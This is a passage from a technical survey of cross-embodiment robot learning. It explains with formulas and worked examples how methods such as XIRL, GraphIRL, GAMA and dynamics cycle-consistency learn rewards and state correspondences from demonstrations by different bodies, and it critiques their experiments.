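Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SeeTraceAct*, give a robot a single video of a person performing a new task. During training, the policy must also predict where the robot's end-effector will appear in each fixed camera's image at $N$ future moments. Sometimes the answer is nowhere, because the arm has left the frame. The loss for position therefore counts only visible points:

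$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{\max\big(1,\sum_n m_n\big)}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n\,\|\hat y_n - y_n\|_1$$

Here $y_n$ is the point's true position in the image, $\hat y_n$ is its predicted position, and $m_n$ is 1 if the point is in the frame and 0 otherwise. A second loss trains the policy to predict $m_n$.

On a real Franka arm with six new tasks, the method succeeded in 42.8 per cent of 180 attempts, compared with 33.3 per cent for the best rival. Son and colleagues did not vary the camera's position, so this gain doesn't show how well the method handles changes in viewpoint. Their simulated tests are more informative about occlusion. In those, the full method succeeded 11.2 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent without any prediction of positions. Success fell to 8.6 per cent when the policy had to predict positions without also learning which points were out of frame, so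 requiring coordinates for points outside the image was worse than requiring none. A humanoid robot stood in for the human demonstrators in these simulations, and the researchers chose the camera that best showed each task's movements.

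## Can a measure of task progress reward any body?

A reward that compares the learner with the demonstrator second by second penalises a body that is merely slower, as the tweezers are with the pens. The alternative is to score each image by how far the task has advanced, regardless of who is doing it or how long it has taken. Zakka and colleagues learn such a score from video with temporal cycle-consistency, which trains an embedding to place corresponding moments of different videos close together, without labels showing which moments correspond.

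### To another video and back

In *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019) used videos of people pouring drinks and doing sports to train networks to make as many frames as possible cycle-consistent between two videos of the same task. To test a frame from the first video, the method finds the frame in the second video with the closest embedding, then finds the frame in the first video closest to that one. The original frame is cycle-consistent if the search returns to it.

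Picking the single closest frame is an abrupt choice that gradient-based training can't adjust smoothly. Dwibedi and colleagues therefore use a soft nearest neighbour, an average over all frames of the second video in which closer frames count for more. If $u_t$ is the embedding of frame $t$ in the first video and $v_j$ that of frame $j$ in the second, the soft neighbour is

$$\tilde v=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{-\|u_t-v_j\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|u_t-v_k\|^2}}$$

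The way back works similarly. Each frame $k$ of the first video gets a weight $\beta_k$ according to its distance from $\tilde v$, and the weighted average of the frame numbers is the return index $\mu$. In the version that Zakka and colleagues use, the loss is the squared error in that index:

$$\beta_k=\frac{e^{-\|\tilde v-u_k\|^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\|\tilde v-u_l\|^2}}, \qquad \mu=\sum_k k\,\beta_k, \qquad L_t=(\mu-t)^2$$

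Suppose the embedding maps each frame to a single number. A slow video has four frames, which map to 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a faster one has three frames, which map to 0, 1.5 and 3. We start from frame 1 of the slow video.

| | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow video, embedding | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fast video, embedding | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | – |
| Weight of fast frames on the way out | 0.316 | 0.669 | 0.016 | – |
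| Weight of slow frames on the way back | 0.189 | 0.568 | 0.231 | 0.013 |

The soft neighbour is about 1.05, the return index about 1.07 and the loss about 0.0045. The cycle returns almost to its starting point, even though the fast video has no frame that exactly matches frame 1. If the second video instead jumped straight from 0 to 3, as happens when a hand drops all the pens in together, the soft neighbour would be 0.14, the return index 0.36 and the loss 0.40, about 90 times as large. To lower the loss, the network has to encode something that changes gradually in both videos, such as the approach to the cup.

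Only 57 per cent of the return weight falls on frame 1. The average is nearly right because the weights on either side of that frame almost balance. Dwibedi and colleagues discourage this spread by dividing the squared error by the variance $\sigma^2$ of the return and adding a penalty $\lambda\log\sigma$. Zakka and colleagues drop both the division and the penalty.

Both versions of the formula treat the second video as an unordered collection of frames. Suppose every hand video runs from 0 to 3 in the embedding while every gripper video runs from 3 down to 0. All the losses are the same as when both run upwards, although full cups now match empty ones, the same kind of swap that can defeat domain confusion. This presumably doesn't happen in practice because one network processes both kinds of image and full cups look alike in both. The comparison with reversed videos in AE2 guards against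 it more directly.

### Distance to the finished task

Once the embedding $\phi$ is trained, XIRL takes the last frame of each of the $N$ demonstrations and averages their embeddings into one goal $g$. The reward for a state is its negative squared distance from that goal:

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi\big(I_i^{\text{last}}\big), \qquad r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s)-g\|^2$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the average distance between first frames and the goal, and it keeps the reward in a range that suits reinforcement learning. In the example above, the goal is 3, so the reward before scaling rises from −9 to −4, then −1, then 0.

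This formula doesn't use a reference trajectory. A gripper that reaches the situation at 2 gets −1 whether it took ten steps or a hundred. Every step short of the goal is penalized, which favors speed, but the pace depends on what the gripper's own body can manage.

Training doesn't need embodiment labels either, whereas domain confusion does. Zakka and colleagues pool all the videos and draw pairs from them, so some pairs show one body and others show two, and the loss is the same for both. The only label XIRL needs is the task, because every video in the pool must show the same one.

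Zakka and colleagues also trained the embedding on their videos of the pens and plotted the reward for new recordings. When a hand moved the pens into the first cup and left them there, the reward ended at about half the level of a complete performance. When a mechanical grabber dropped the pens outside the second cup, the reward ended low. These plots are encouraging, but they cover only a handful of videos, the bodies shown were already in the training data, and no robot learned from this reward.

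### Four bodies and three blocks

The main test was X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulated world in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a pink zone. The agent's body is either a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two arms that open and close. The long stick can sweep all the blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time. Zakka and colleagues trained an expert policy for each body on the true reward and kept 1,000 successful demonstrations from each. These averaged 48 steps for the long stick, 60 for the medium one, 82 for the short one and 111 for the gripper.

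In each of four experiments, the researchers held out one body, trained the embedding on the other three, froze it, and used the resulting reward to train the missing body by reinforcement learning. They compared three other learned rewards:

- a classifier that recognises final frames;
- distance to the goal in a single-camera time-contrastive embedding;
- distance to the goal in an invariant feature space, which an earlier method learns from pairs of states that it assumes to match because they occur at the same time.

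Over five runs per body, the held-out agents learned clearly better from XIRL's reward than from any of these, and at least as quickly as agents trained on the true reward. This is plausible because the true reward counts only the blocks already in the zone. An agent gets no true reward for lining up behind a block, whereas the learned reward rises along the way.

The four experiments differ in difficulty. When the medium stick is left out, the training data still includes a slightly longer stick and a slightly shorter one. Leaving out the gripper is a better test, because the other three bodies are sticks that cannot grasp. Even then, the blocks, the zone and the overhead view stay the same, so the body is almost the only thing new to the embedding. The policies received coordinates instead of images, so only the reward depended on vision.

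### Human videos and a simulated arm

Zakka and colleagues tested human demonstrations using a task and videos from *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020). That paper introduces RLV, which adds human video to a robot's own trial and error. The videos lack robot commands and rewards, so RLV supplies both. It trains an inverse dynamics model on the robot's experience and uses domain confusion to make human and robot features similar. The model then estimates which robot command would have produced each change in the human video. For rewards, RLV gives the last step of every video a large reward and all other steps a small one.

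The labels can be crude. In a simulated pushing task, Schmeckpeper and colleagues replaced the guessed actions with zeros, and the robot still learned faster at first than without any demonstrations, although it settled on a worse policy. When they set all the demonstration rewards to zero, the robot learned more slowly than with the usual labels but still reached the best solution. One reason is that the robot's own attempts receive the true reward, which can correct errors from the videos. Human video in RLV therefore speeds up the search for a policy and doesn't have to define the task. With videos of people pushing an object or opening a drawer, a simulated robot needed about half as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning to reach the same performance.

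Zakka and colleagues trained XIRL's embedding on the human pushing videos alone and used its reward to teach a simulated Sawyer arm to push a puck. Learning took fewer samples than with RLV or the task's own sparse reward. The comparison with RLV is loose because the researchers took RLV's results from its paper, which used a different implementation of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

They also claim that XIRL has a practical advantage over RLV because it doesn't need people to pair up matching human and robot frames. This is out of date, since RLV doesn't need pairs either. A bug in their code had led Schmeckpeper and colleagues to say that RLV used paired data, but they have corrected their paper to say that none of their experiments did.

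Neither team trained a policy on a real robot, and both mention the pandemic as the reason.

### Object relations instead of pixels

Human videos usually differ from the learner's setting in the table, lighting and objects, as well as in the demonstrator's body. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, observed that XIRL measures progress much less accurately when the demonstrations don't look like the learner's surroundings. Their method, GraphIRL, discards the pixels before applying XIRL's cycle loss and goal distance.

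An existing detector draws a box around each object and around the hand or gripper. GraphIRL describes box $i$ by a short list $o_i$, which contains the coordinates of two corners and the distances between the centres of the objects. A network then processes each object by itself and together with every other object, and averages the results:

$$\psi=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi_{\text{agg}}\Big(\phi_{\text{s}}(o_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\phi_{\text{in}}(o_i,o_j)\Big)$$

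Here $m$ is the number of objects and the three functions $\phi$ are small networks. A red pen on a pale table and a blue pen on a dark one give the same $\psi$ if the boxes are in the same places. The body is also represented only by a box.

Kumar and colleagues made a version of X-MAGICAL with randomised appearance. They learned the reward from three bodies in the original version and used it to train the fourth in the randomised one. The gripper succeeded in 58 per cent of episodes with GraphIRL and 35 per cent with XIRL, and the long stick succeeded in 99 per cent with GraphIRL and 56 per cent with XIRL. When the reward was learned in the randomised version and used in the original, GraphIRL did better than XIRL for three of the four bodies.

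The next experiment used videos of people performing three tasks: 256 of reaching a marker, 198 of pushing an object and 162 of putting a peg in a box. A simulated xArm trained on the GraphIRL reward alone reached the marker every time and pushed the cube to its goal in 83 per cent of episodes. With XIRL's reward, it succeeded in 48 per cent of episodes on reaching and 19 per cent on pushing. The GraphIRL reward, learned from human video, also beat a reward hand-written for the pushing task, which led to 51 per cent success.

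Finally, the researchers ran the trained policies on a real arm. The table converts their success rates into successes out of 15 attempts.

| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Push | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Peg in box | 1 | 9 | 8 |

GraphIRL's advantage over XIRL is large on every task. GraphIRL and the hand-written reward differ by only one or two attempts, too few to call either better. All the learning took place in simulation, so these trials test how well the policies transfer to hardware. The learned rewards never scored images of the real arm.

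Success at simulated pushing fell from 80 to 61 per cent when Kumar and colleagues stopped modelling pairs of objects and fed all the boxes into an ordinary network instead. With only a quarter of the videos, success was still 67 per cent.

GraphIRL misses whatever an object's bounding box leaves out. A jug can have the same box whether it is full or empty, and a pen standing in a cup may have almost the same box as a pen standing behind the cup. GraphIRL therefore suits tasks in which success depends on where objects are.

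### When some demonstrations fail

XIRL assumes that every demonstration succeeds. This matters for the goal, which is an average of final frames, but more for the embedding. Suppose the slow video, with frames at 0, 1, 2 and 3, is paired with a failed attempt in which the agent makes no progress. An accurate embedding would put every frame of the failure at 0. A cycle from the last frame of the success would then return to 0.29 instead of 3, a loss of 7.3, compared with 0.13 when the second video is the fast success. The network can lower the loss by spreading the failure's frames from 0 to 3, which marks the last one as a finished task.

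Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested this on X-MAGICAL. They added random actions to good policies and selected 200 training demonstrations per body, split evenly by the number of blocks that ended up in the zone. To rule out a bad goal as the cause of any failure, they computed the goal from states known to be successful. XIRL still performed so badly that the held-out medium stick couldn't get a single block close to the zone. The reward also rose sharply at the end of a failed attempt, as expected from the argument above.

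Two remedies helped, and both bring in a person's judgement of how well each attempt went. The first, X-RLHF, drops the cycle loss and the goal, and learns a reward $\hat r$ directly from comparisons between two videos. It assumes that a person prefers video $A$ to video $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in A}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in A}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in B}\hat r(s)}$$

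and adjusts $\hat r$ until the predicted preferences fit the recorded ones. The two videos may show different bodies. The other remedy, XIRL-Buckets, sorts the videos by quality into 18 groups and applies the cycle loss only within a group, so that complete failures never have to line up with successes.

The table shows how often each reward ranked two attempts by the medium stick in the right order, and how well the medium stick then learned. XTriplets, another variant, learns an embedding from rankings of three videos at a time.

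| Reward | Demonstrations | Pairs ranked correctly | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | All successful | 84% | Best, pushes in all three blocks |
| X-RLHF | Mixed | 85% | Good, but clearly below XIRL on successes |
| XIRL-Buckets | Mixed | 71% | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| Goal classifier | Mixed | 76% | Poor |
| XTriplets | Mixed | 67% | Poor |
| XIRL | Mixed | 75% | Worst |

XIRL-Buckets ranked fewer pairs correctly than XIRL on the same kind of data, yet it produced a far better policy, so accuracy on recorded videos is a poor guide to whether a reward will train a good policy. X-RLHF ranked attempts most accurately, but its agent gathered as many blocks as it could in a single push, and the reward gave it little incentive to go back for a third block once two were in. When XIRL was trained on successes, its reward kept rising even while the agent turned away from the zone to fetch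 another block. A measure of progress should rise during that step, whereas one based only on distance on the table would not.

Mattson and colleagues generated the 5,000 preferences and the quality groups from the true reward, not from human judgments. Real annotators would make mistakes, and they might disagree about whether a gripper's flawed attempt was better than a stick's. XIRL-Buckets at least needs only about 600 ratings, instead of thousands of comparisons. The policy results are also limited to the medium stick, the easiest body to interpolate.

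### States that no demonstrator visited

A reinforcement learning agent starts by acting almost at random and soon reaches states that appear in no demonstration. The cycle loss doesn't constrain the embeddings of these states, because it uses only frames from the videos. Zakka and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the embedding to generalise from successful trajectories. If the embedding happens to place a useless state close to the goal, that state earns a high reward, and the agent is likely to find it because it is trained to maximise reward.

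Mattson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the results in their table. A reward can rank most recorded attempts correctly and still be badly wrong in a small region that matters. If a set of videos made in advance contains no examples from that region, no accuracy score computed on those videos would reveal the error.

It can also be hard to say what the right value would be. In one plot by Zakka and colleagues, a simulated arm collides with a drawer instead of opening it, and XIRL's reward gives it partial credit for having moved towards the drawer. They count this as a benefit, because the true reward stays at zero and gives the learner no guidance. It probably is a benefit early in training, but an arm that can't find the handle might also learn to lean against the drawer, because an episode of leaning would earn more than an episode of moving around in empty space.

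### Tasks with several endings, or none

Averaging the final frames assumes that a finished task always looks much the same to the embedding. The exact effect of the average follows from an identity. If $g_i$ is the final embedding of demonstration $i$, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\phi(s)-g_i\|^2=\|\phi(s)-g\|^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|g_i-g\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on $s$, so moving towards $g$ is the same as reducing the average squared distance to all the endings, and the best state is a compromise between them. Suppose half the demonstrators put the pens in a cup on the left, which the embedding places at −3, and half in a cup on the right, at 3. The goal is then at 0. If the untouched table is also at 0, the learner gets the highest possible reward before it has moved.

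Training discourages an embedding that separates the endings of two videos, because a cycle from the full cup in one video through the other video would not return to its start. The loss can bring the two endings together if the network can recognise what they share. GraphIRL makes this easier when the goal position varies, because the distance between an object and its target is zero at the end wherever the target is. Kumar and colleagues deliberately varied the goal position in the demonstrations they collected.

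Some tasks, such as running, have no ending. The last frame of a running video shows an arbitrary moment of a stride, so the distance to it doesn't measure how well the agent runs. DIFF-IL bases part of its reward on time labels, which don't depend on a single goal image.

### Repeated and missing steps

Two people may put pens in a cup in different orders, or one may stop to answer the phone. The cycle loss doesn't strictly require a shared order, because it ignores the order of the second video's frames. It does require every frame to have a counterpart that leads back to a single place in the first video.

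A video that repeats a moment fails the second requirement. Suppose the tweezers close on a pen at frame 2 and again at frame 8, with the same embedding both times. A correct match from frame 2 then returns half of the weight to frame 2 and half to frame 8, so the average return index is 5 and the loss is 9, as if the match had been badly wrong.

Donahue and Elhamifar (2024) generalise the method to deal with this in *Learning to Predict Activity Progress by Self-Supervised Video Alignment*. They approximate the outgoing weights $\alpha$ by a mixture of several bell curves over time and compute a separate soft neighbour for each curve. A frame that matches two moments then keeps both matches instead of their average. On the way back, only frames in a window around the starting point count, so the repetition at frame 8 no longer pulls the return index away from 2.

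For frames with no counterpart, such as the phone call, a small network looks at the other video and estimates a probability $p$ that the frame should be dropped. With $L$ as the combined cycle loss, training minimises

$$(1-p)\,L+\frac{p}{L}$$

A frame with $p$ near 0 has to match the other video well. If $p$ is near 1, the expression is small only when $L$ is large, so the network keeps the frame away from everything in the other video.

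Donahue and Elhamifar measured the gap between estimated and true progress on everyday videos with repeated, reordered and irrelevant steps. On EgoProceL, a collection of first-person videos, the average error fell from 34.0 per cent with the original method to 13.6 per cent. On COIN, a set of instructional videos, it fell from 28.7 to 21.4 per cent, only slightly below the 22.7 per cent of an older alignment method. True progress is partly a convention in these tests, because Donahue and Elhamifar count each step as an equal share of the task, however long it takes, and count irrelevant stretches as no progress.

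The greater tolerance may be a drawback for a robot. Closing on the first pen looks much like closing on the fifth, but the two are far apart in task progress. The original loss of 9 pushes the network to tell them apart, for example by the number of pens left on the table. Restricting the return to a window removes some of that pressure.

There is a more serious obstacle to using their progress estimate as a reward. Donahue and Elhamifar don't measure the distance to a goal. They add up the distance that the video has travelled in the embedding so far, and divide by $\hat G$, the average total for the training videos:

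$$\hat\pi(u_i)=\frac{1}{\hat G}\sum_{t=1}^{i-1}\|u_{t+1}-u_t\|$$

This works for recordings of people who are making progress on the task, but the sum can never go down. A robot that dropped a pen into the cup, took it out and dropped it in again would be credited with progress each time, whereas XIRL's reward falls when the pen comes out. Donahue and Elhamifar tested their method only on human videos, so no learner could exploit this. The embedding itself doesn't have the problem. *BATCH* (Liu and Song, 2026) uses an embedding of this kind to find matching human and robot clips for training a policy, with no progress reward.

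## Can states of two bodies be matched without paired examples?

A progress reward measures how far a task has advanced, but the gripper still has to find the movements by trial and error. A correspondence that matches each hand state to a gripper state would be more useful, because we could then translate the whole demonstration, or even the demonstrator's policy, into terms the gripper can use.

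A map from demonstrator states to learner states would be easy to learn from paired data, in which each demonstrator state is labeled with the matching learner state. Nobody has such labels for a hand and a gripper, and for many states the right label is unclear. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence that two states match, such as when they occur in a task, how actions change them, or how far they are from other states.

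### Pairs taken from the clock

Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*, used timing. They assume that both robots have already learned some simple tasks, called proxy tasks, and that only one of them has learned the task of interest. For each proxy task, they pair the state one robot reaches at a given time step with the state the other reaches at the same step. Two networks, $f_E$ for the demonstrator and $f_L$ for the learner, then map the paired states into a common feature space by minimising

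$$\sum_{(s_E,s_L)\in\mathcal{P}} \|f_E(s_E)-f_L(s_L)\| + \|s_E-D_E(f_E(s_E))\| + \|s_L-D_L(f_L(s_L))\|$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the list of pairs. The first term pulls matching states together. On its own, it would be zero if both networks output zero for every state. The decoders $D_E$ and $D_L$ prevent this because they have to reconstruct each robot's state from its features, which encourages the features to keep as much as possible of what the robots share.

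On the new task, the learner receives the task's own reward, minus a penalty for the distance between its features and the demonstrator's at the same time step. Because the reward already defines the task, the demonstration only has to guide the learner's exploration.

In the main test, the demonstrator was a simulated arm with three links and the learner was one with four. The learner had to reach through a narrow opening and press a button. Its reward measured only how far the button was from its target position, so the reward gave no guidance until the arm touched the button. Without transfer, the arm never succeeded in 75 training iterations. With features learned from three proxy tasks (reaching, inserting a peg and moving a block), it succeeded almost every time after 7 iterations. Features from all three tasks worked better than features from any one.

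Gupta and colleagues also transferred a block-pulling skill from an arm with motors at its joints to one moved by tendons. The second arm's state contained tendon lengths and velocities but no joint angles, so the two states could not be matched entry by entry. A network trained to predict the learner's state directly from the demonstrator's gave only limited transfer, probably because parts of one arm's state have no counterpart in the other's.

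Pairing by time step assumes that both robots work at about the same rate. If both arms swing from 0 to 90 degrees, but the demonstrator takes 10 steps and then waits while the learner takes 20, then step 10 pairs a demonstrator arm at 90 degrees with a learner arm that hasn't got there yet.

| Time step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0° | 45° | 90° | 90° | 90° |
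| Learner | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |

These pairs match the demonstrator's 90 degrees with the learner's 45, 67.5 and 90. To give every pair matching features, $f_L$ has to produce the same features throughout the second half of the learner's swing. On a new task, a learner that stopped at 45 degrees would then not be penalized for failing to finish. The decoder discourages this loss of detail, but the wrong pairs still encourage it.

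To improve the pairs, Gupta and colleagues alternate between training the features on the current pairs and using dynamic time warping in the feature space to find better ones. This did about as well as pairing by time step in both experiments, but the experiments hardly tested it. The researchers note that in the tendon experiment, the two arms' movements were probably already well aligned in time. The first round also relies on the time-step pairs, so if training on those maps half of a movement to one point, the warping has little information for finding better pairs.

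### What a correct map must preserve

Kim and colleagues wanted to do without matched frames, so they first defined what a correct map is. They assume deterministic dynamics, so $P(s,a)$ here means the state that follows from $s$ and $a$. Let $O(s,a)=1$ if some optimal policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and 0 otherwise. A reduction from the learner's MDP to the demonstrator's consists of a state map $f$ and an action map $h$ that satisfy three conditions:

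- If $O_E(f(s),h(a))=1$, then $O_L(s,a)=1$.
- For every $(s_E,a_E)$ with $O_E(s_E,a_E)=1$, some learner state maps to $s_E$ and some learner action maps to $a_E$.
- If $O_E(f(s),h(a))=1$, then $f(P_L(s,a))=P_E(f(s),h(a))$.

The first condition requires that any action that is optimal after translation also be optimal for the learner. The second requires that everything the demonstrator does optimally have a counterpart for the learner. The third requires that acting first and then translating the result lead to the same demonstrator state as translating first and then acting.

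A reduction can merge states. Suppose the learner is a gripper with a wrist that turns, the demonstrator is a gripper without one, and the task is to put a pen in a cup, which doesn't depend on the wrist's angle. The state map can then ignore the angle, and the action map can translate both "lift" and "lift while turning the wrist" as "lift". Two MDPs are alignable if a reduction exists in at least one direction. If the task needs joints that the learner lacks, no meaningful correspondence exists.

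Kim and colleagues use the maps to build a composite policy for the learner:

$$\hat\pi_L = g\circ\pi_E\circ f$$

The learner uses $f$ to map its state to a demonstrator state, looks up the action that the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ takes there, and uses $g$ to map that action to one of its own. The map $g$ must return a learner action that $h$ maps back to the demonstrator's action $a$, so $h(g(a))=a$. It can return either of the gripper's two versions of "lift". The researchers prove that if $f$ and $h$ form a reduction and $\pi_E$ is optimal for the demonstrator, then, under a technical assumption, the composite policy is optimal for the learner.

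A map that works for one task may fail on the next. If $\Gamma_i$ is the set of reductions that work for proxy task $i$, the learner needs a map from the intersection

$$\Gamma_1\cap\Gamma_2\cap\dots\cap\Gamma_N$$

which can only shrink as tasks are added. For example, suppose each agent has a panel of four buttons and we want to match the buttons one to one. There are 24 ways to do this. If both agents demonstrate how to start a machine, which takes one particular button on each panel, only 6 ways remain. A second task that uses a different button leaves 2, and a third leaves 1. The final map may still fail on a new task that doesn't share a reduction with the old ones.

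In the button example, "unpaired" means that no one has to match individual frames, though someone still has to know that both agents were starting the machine.

### Learning the maps from demonstrations

The algorithm that Kim and colleagues derive from this theory is GAMA (Generative Adversarial MDP Alignment). It looks for maps that minimise

$$-J(\hat\pi_L)+\lambda\, d\big(\sigma_{L\to E},\,\sigma_E\big)$$

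Here $J$ is the composite policy's performance in the learner's domain, and $\sigma_E$ is the distribution of the demonstrator's transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The distribution of the composite policy's transitions, after translation into the demonstrator's domain, is $\sigma_{L\to E}$, and $d$ measures the difference between the two distributions.

Both terms are necessary. Maps optimized only for performance might reproduce the right actions on the proxy tasks without preserving what happens next. If the maps only had to match transitions, the translated movements might resemble the demonstrator's while the learner performs badly in its own domain. If the MDPs are alignable, some pair of maps satisfies both objectives fully. Conversely, if such a pair exists and $g$ never gives two demonstrator actions the same translation, the MDPs are alignable.

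In practice, GAMA has no reward to compute $J$ from, so it trains the composite policy to reproduce the learner's demonstrations of the proxy tasks. A separate discriminator for each task compares the policy's transitions with the demonstrated ones, and a learned model of the learner's dynamics predicts the next states. For a new task, GAMA fits a policy to the demonstrator's recordings and puts it between the two maps. The learner needs no practice on the new task, but the recordings must include the demonstrator's actions, which human video lacks.

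Kim and colleagues first tested the state map on three pairs of simulated domains where they knew the correct answer. The table shows the average error.

| Domains | GAMA | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Two pendulums | 0.057 | 0.72 |
| A pendulum and a pole on a cart | 0.178 | 1.62 |
| A two-link arm in two views | 0.092 | 5.12 |

GAMA's errors are 9 to 56 times smaller. The demonstrations had varied starting states, and some were twice as long as others, which disadvantages methods that rely on time alignment. The method of Gupta and colleagues, for example, had errors of 2.50, 1.62 and 12.41, even though it used dynamic time warping to find pairs. The comparison therefore shows how these methods perform without good pairs, but gives little evidence of how they would perform with them.

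In the next test, a three-link arm demonstrated and a two-link arm learned. The proxy tasks were to reach for various goals, and the new tasks were to reach for 12 goals placed as far as possible from the old ones, or to push a block. The two arms may not be exactly alignable, but GAMA learned to match their first joint angles and how far each arm was folded. It could also translate the three-link arm's demonstrations, and the translations were about as useful for training as demonstrations by the two-link arm.

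Kim and colleagues also compared GAMA with the domain-confusion method of Stadie and colleagues. Both methods learned to reach for new goals when the viewpoint was offset by 30 degrees. In a second test, the offset was 180 degrees and the arm had to trace letters as fast as possible, without slowing down at the corners. GAMA still worked, but domain confusion failed. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger difference in viewpoint, which is plausible, but the task also changed, so the result doesn't show whether domain confusion would have failed at 180 degrees on the reaching task. It also doesn't show at what angle domain confusion stops working.

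One method, SAIL, beat GAMA. It trains a learner to match the demonstrator's states, and it did better even than cloning demonstrations from the learner's own body. However, SAIL's learner could practise in a simulator of its own domain, while GAMA used only recordings. GAMA is therefore most attractive when practice is expensive or dangerous.

### Matching states when actions are missing

Raychaudhuri and colleagues removed the need for the demonstrator's actions. They learn a map $\psi$ from demonstrator states to learner states and a map $\phi$ in the opposite direction. A discriminator for each proxy task compares translated pairs of consecutive states with real ones from the learner. This alone allows many wrong maps, so translating a state and then translating it back must also return the original:

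$$\phi(\psi(s_E))\approx s_E,\qquad \psi(\phi(s_L))\approx s_L$$

Even this round trip permits serious errors. The first moments of a task could map to the last and back again, and the round trip would still be perfect. Raychaudhuri and colleagues therefore train an estimator on each agent's recorded sequences of states to predict a state's position in time, with the target

$$p_t=\gamma^{\,H-t}$$

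where $H$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The target rises towards 1 at the end of the task. A state and its translation must have similar values, which stops the map from exchanging beginnings and endings.

The formula counts the steps that remain, not the share of the task completed, so a difference in speed still causes some error. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value halfway through a 20-step task is 0.35. In a 40-step version, the value is 0.12 at the halfway point and reaches 0.35 only three-quarters of the way through. The loss is therefore lower when the faster agent's midpoint is matched with the slower agent's three-quarter point. A label based on the share of the demonstration completed, as in DIFF-IL, would avoid this. In the experiments, demonstrations differed in length by a factor of at most 1.5, which limits the error.

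The method also learns features shared by both domains, using a form of domain confusion within each proxy task. It then translates the demonstrations of the new task into learner states. An inverse dynamics model, trained on the learner's random exploration, infers the actions, and behavioural cloning produces the policy.

The table gives average scores over 10 runs on six simulated transfers, where 1 is expert performance. The demonstrator comes first in each row.

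| Transfer | Best rival | Full method | Without position in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm seen from 180 degrees away, reaching | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| The same change of view, tracing a letter | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Two-link arm with doubled friction to a normal one | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Three-link arm to two-link arm | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Six-legged "ant" to four-legged one | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
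| Four-legged "ant" to two-legged "cheetah" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Using position in time helped on every transfer, though some averages in the last column come from runs with very different scores. When the bodies differed most, the method without it did worse than CycleGAN, an image-translation method that relies on the round trip. CycleGAN was the best of the competing methods on that transfer, so a simple map can sometimes work even between very different bodies. The letter task was also fairly easy for a linear map, which scored 0.86.

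The full method also trains on the demonstrator's recordings of the new task while learning the maps. Without this step, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on the first transfer and from 0.78 to 0.46 between the two ants. More proxy tasks generally helped, as Kim and colleagues' theory predicts.

### Testing a match by acting

Proxy tasks require both agents to have some skills already. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency*, learn the map mostly from agents that move at random. If two states match and the agents take matching actions, the next states should match too. Let $G$ translate states from the first domain to the second, let $H$ translate actions, and let $F$ predict the next state in the second domain. The loss is

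$$\big\|\,G(x_{t+1})-F\big(G(x_t),\,H(x_t,a_t)\big)\big\|_1$$

The first part takes the step in one domain, then translates the result. The second part translates the state and action first, then takes the step in the other domain. This is the third condition of Kim and colleagues, applied to all recorded movements instead of only optimal ones.

For example, suppose two agents can each step left or right along a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4. A map between their states that exchanges squares 2 and 3 passes the round-trip test, because exchanging them twice restores the original. But the map is inconsistent with the dynamics. One agent can step from square 1 to square 2, which the map translates as a move from 1 to 3, and the other agent can't make that move in a single step.

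Zhang and colleagues train $F$ first and then freeze it. Otherwise, the networks could make the loss zero by translating every state to zero and predicting zero as the next state. Discriminators also push the translated states and actions to resemble real ones.

One set of simulations used the same body in both domains, but the first domain showed it in images and the second gave its state as numbers. A policy trained on the numbers was run on images translated into numbers, and it moved a simulated arm to its target in 92 per cent of attempts. When the images were translated with CycleGAN, which ignores dynamics, the arm never reached its target.

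The researchers also transferred policies between bodies. A policy for a two-legged cheetah scored 6,270 points on its own body and 2,471 on a three-legged one, without further training. A policy for a three-limbed swimmer scored 366 on its own body and 204 on a four-limbed one. CycleGAN scored −43 and 14 on the same transfers. The matches came from both random movement and a hand-made rule, which was the starting point for the action map. The rule copied the actions of the joints that both bodies have and gave each extra joint the action of its nearest neighbour. Without further learning, the rule failed completely, but it gave the method some information about which limbs correspond.

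Zhang and colleagues trained a model to infer the position of a real xArm's end-effector from video, using about 11,000 random movements and a simulated copy of the arm but no matched images and states. The error was 0.025 on new random movements and 0.033 on smooth ones, compared with 0.18 and 0.21 for CycleGAN. This is good evidence that images can be matched to states without paired examples, but both domains contained the same arm and used the same commands, so the experiment didn't test matching between different bodies.

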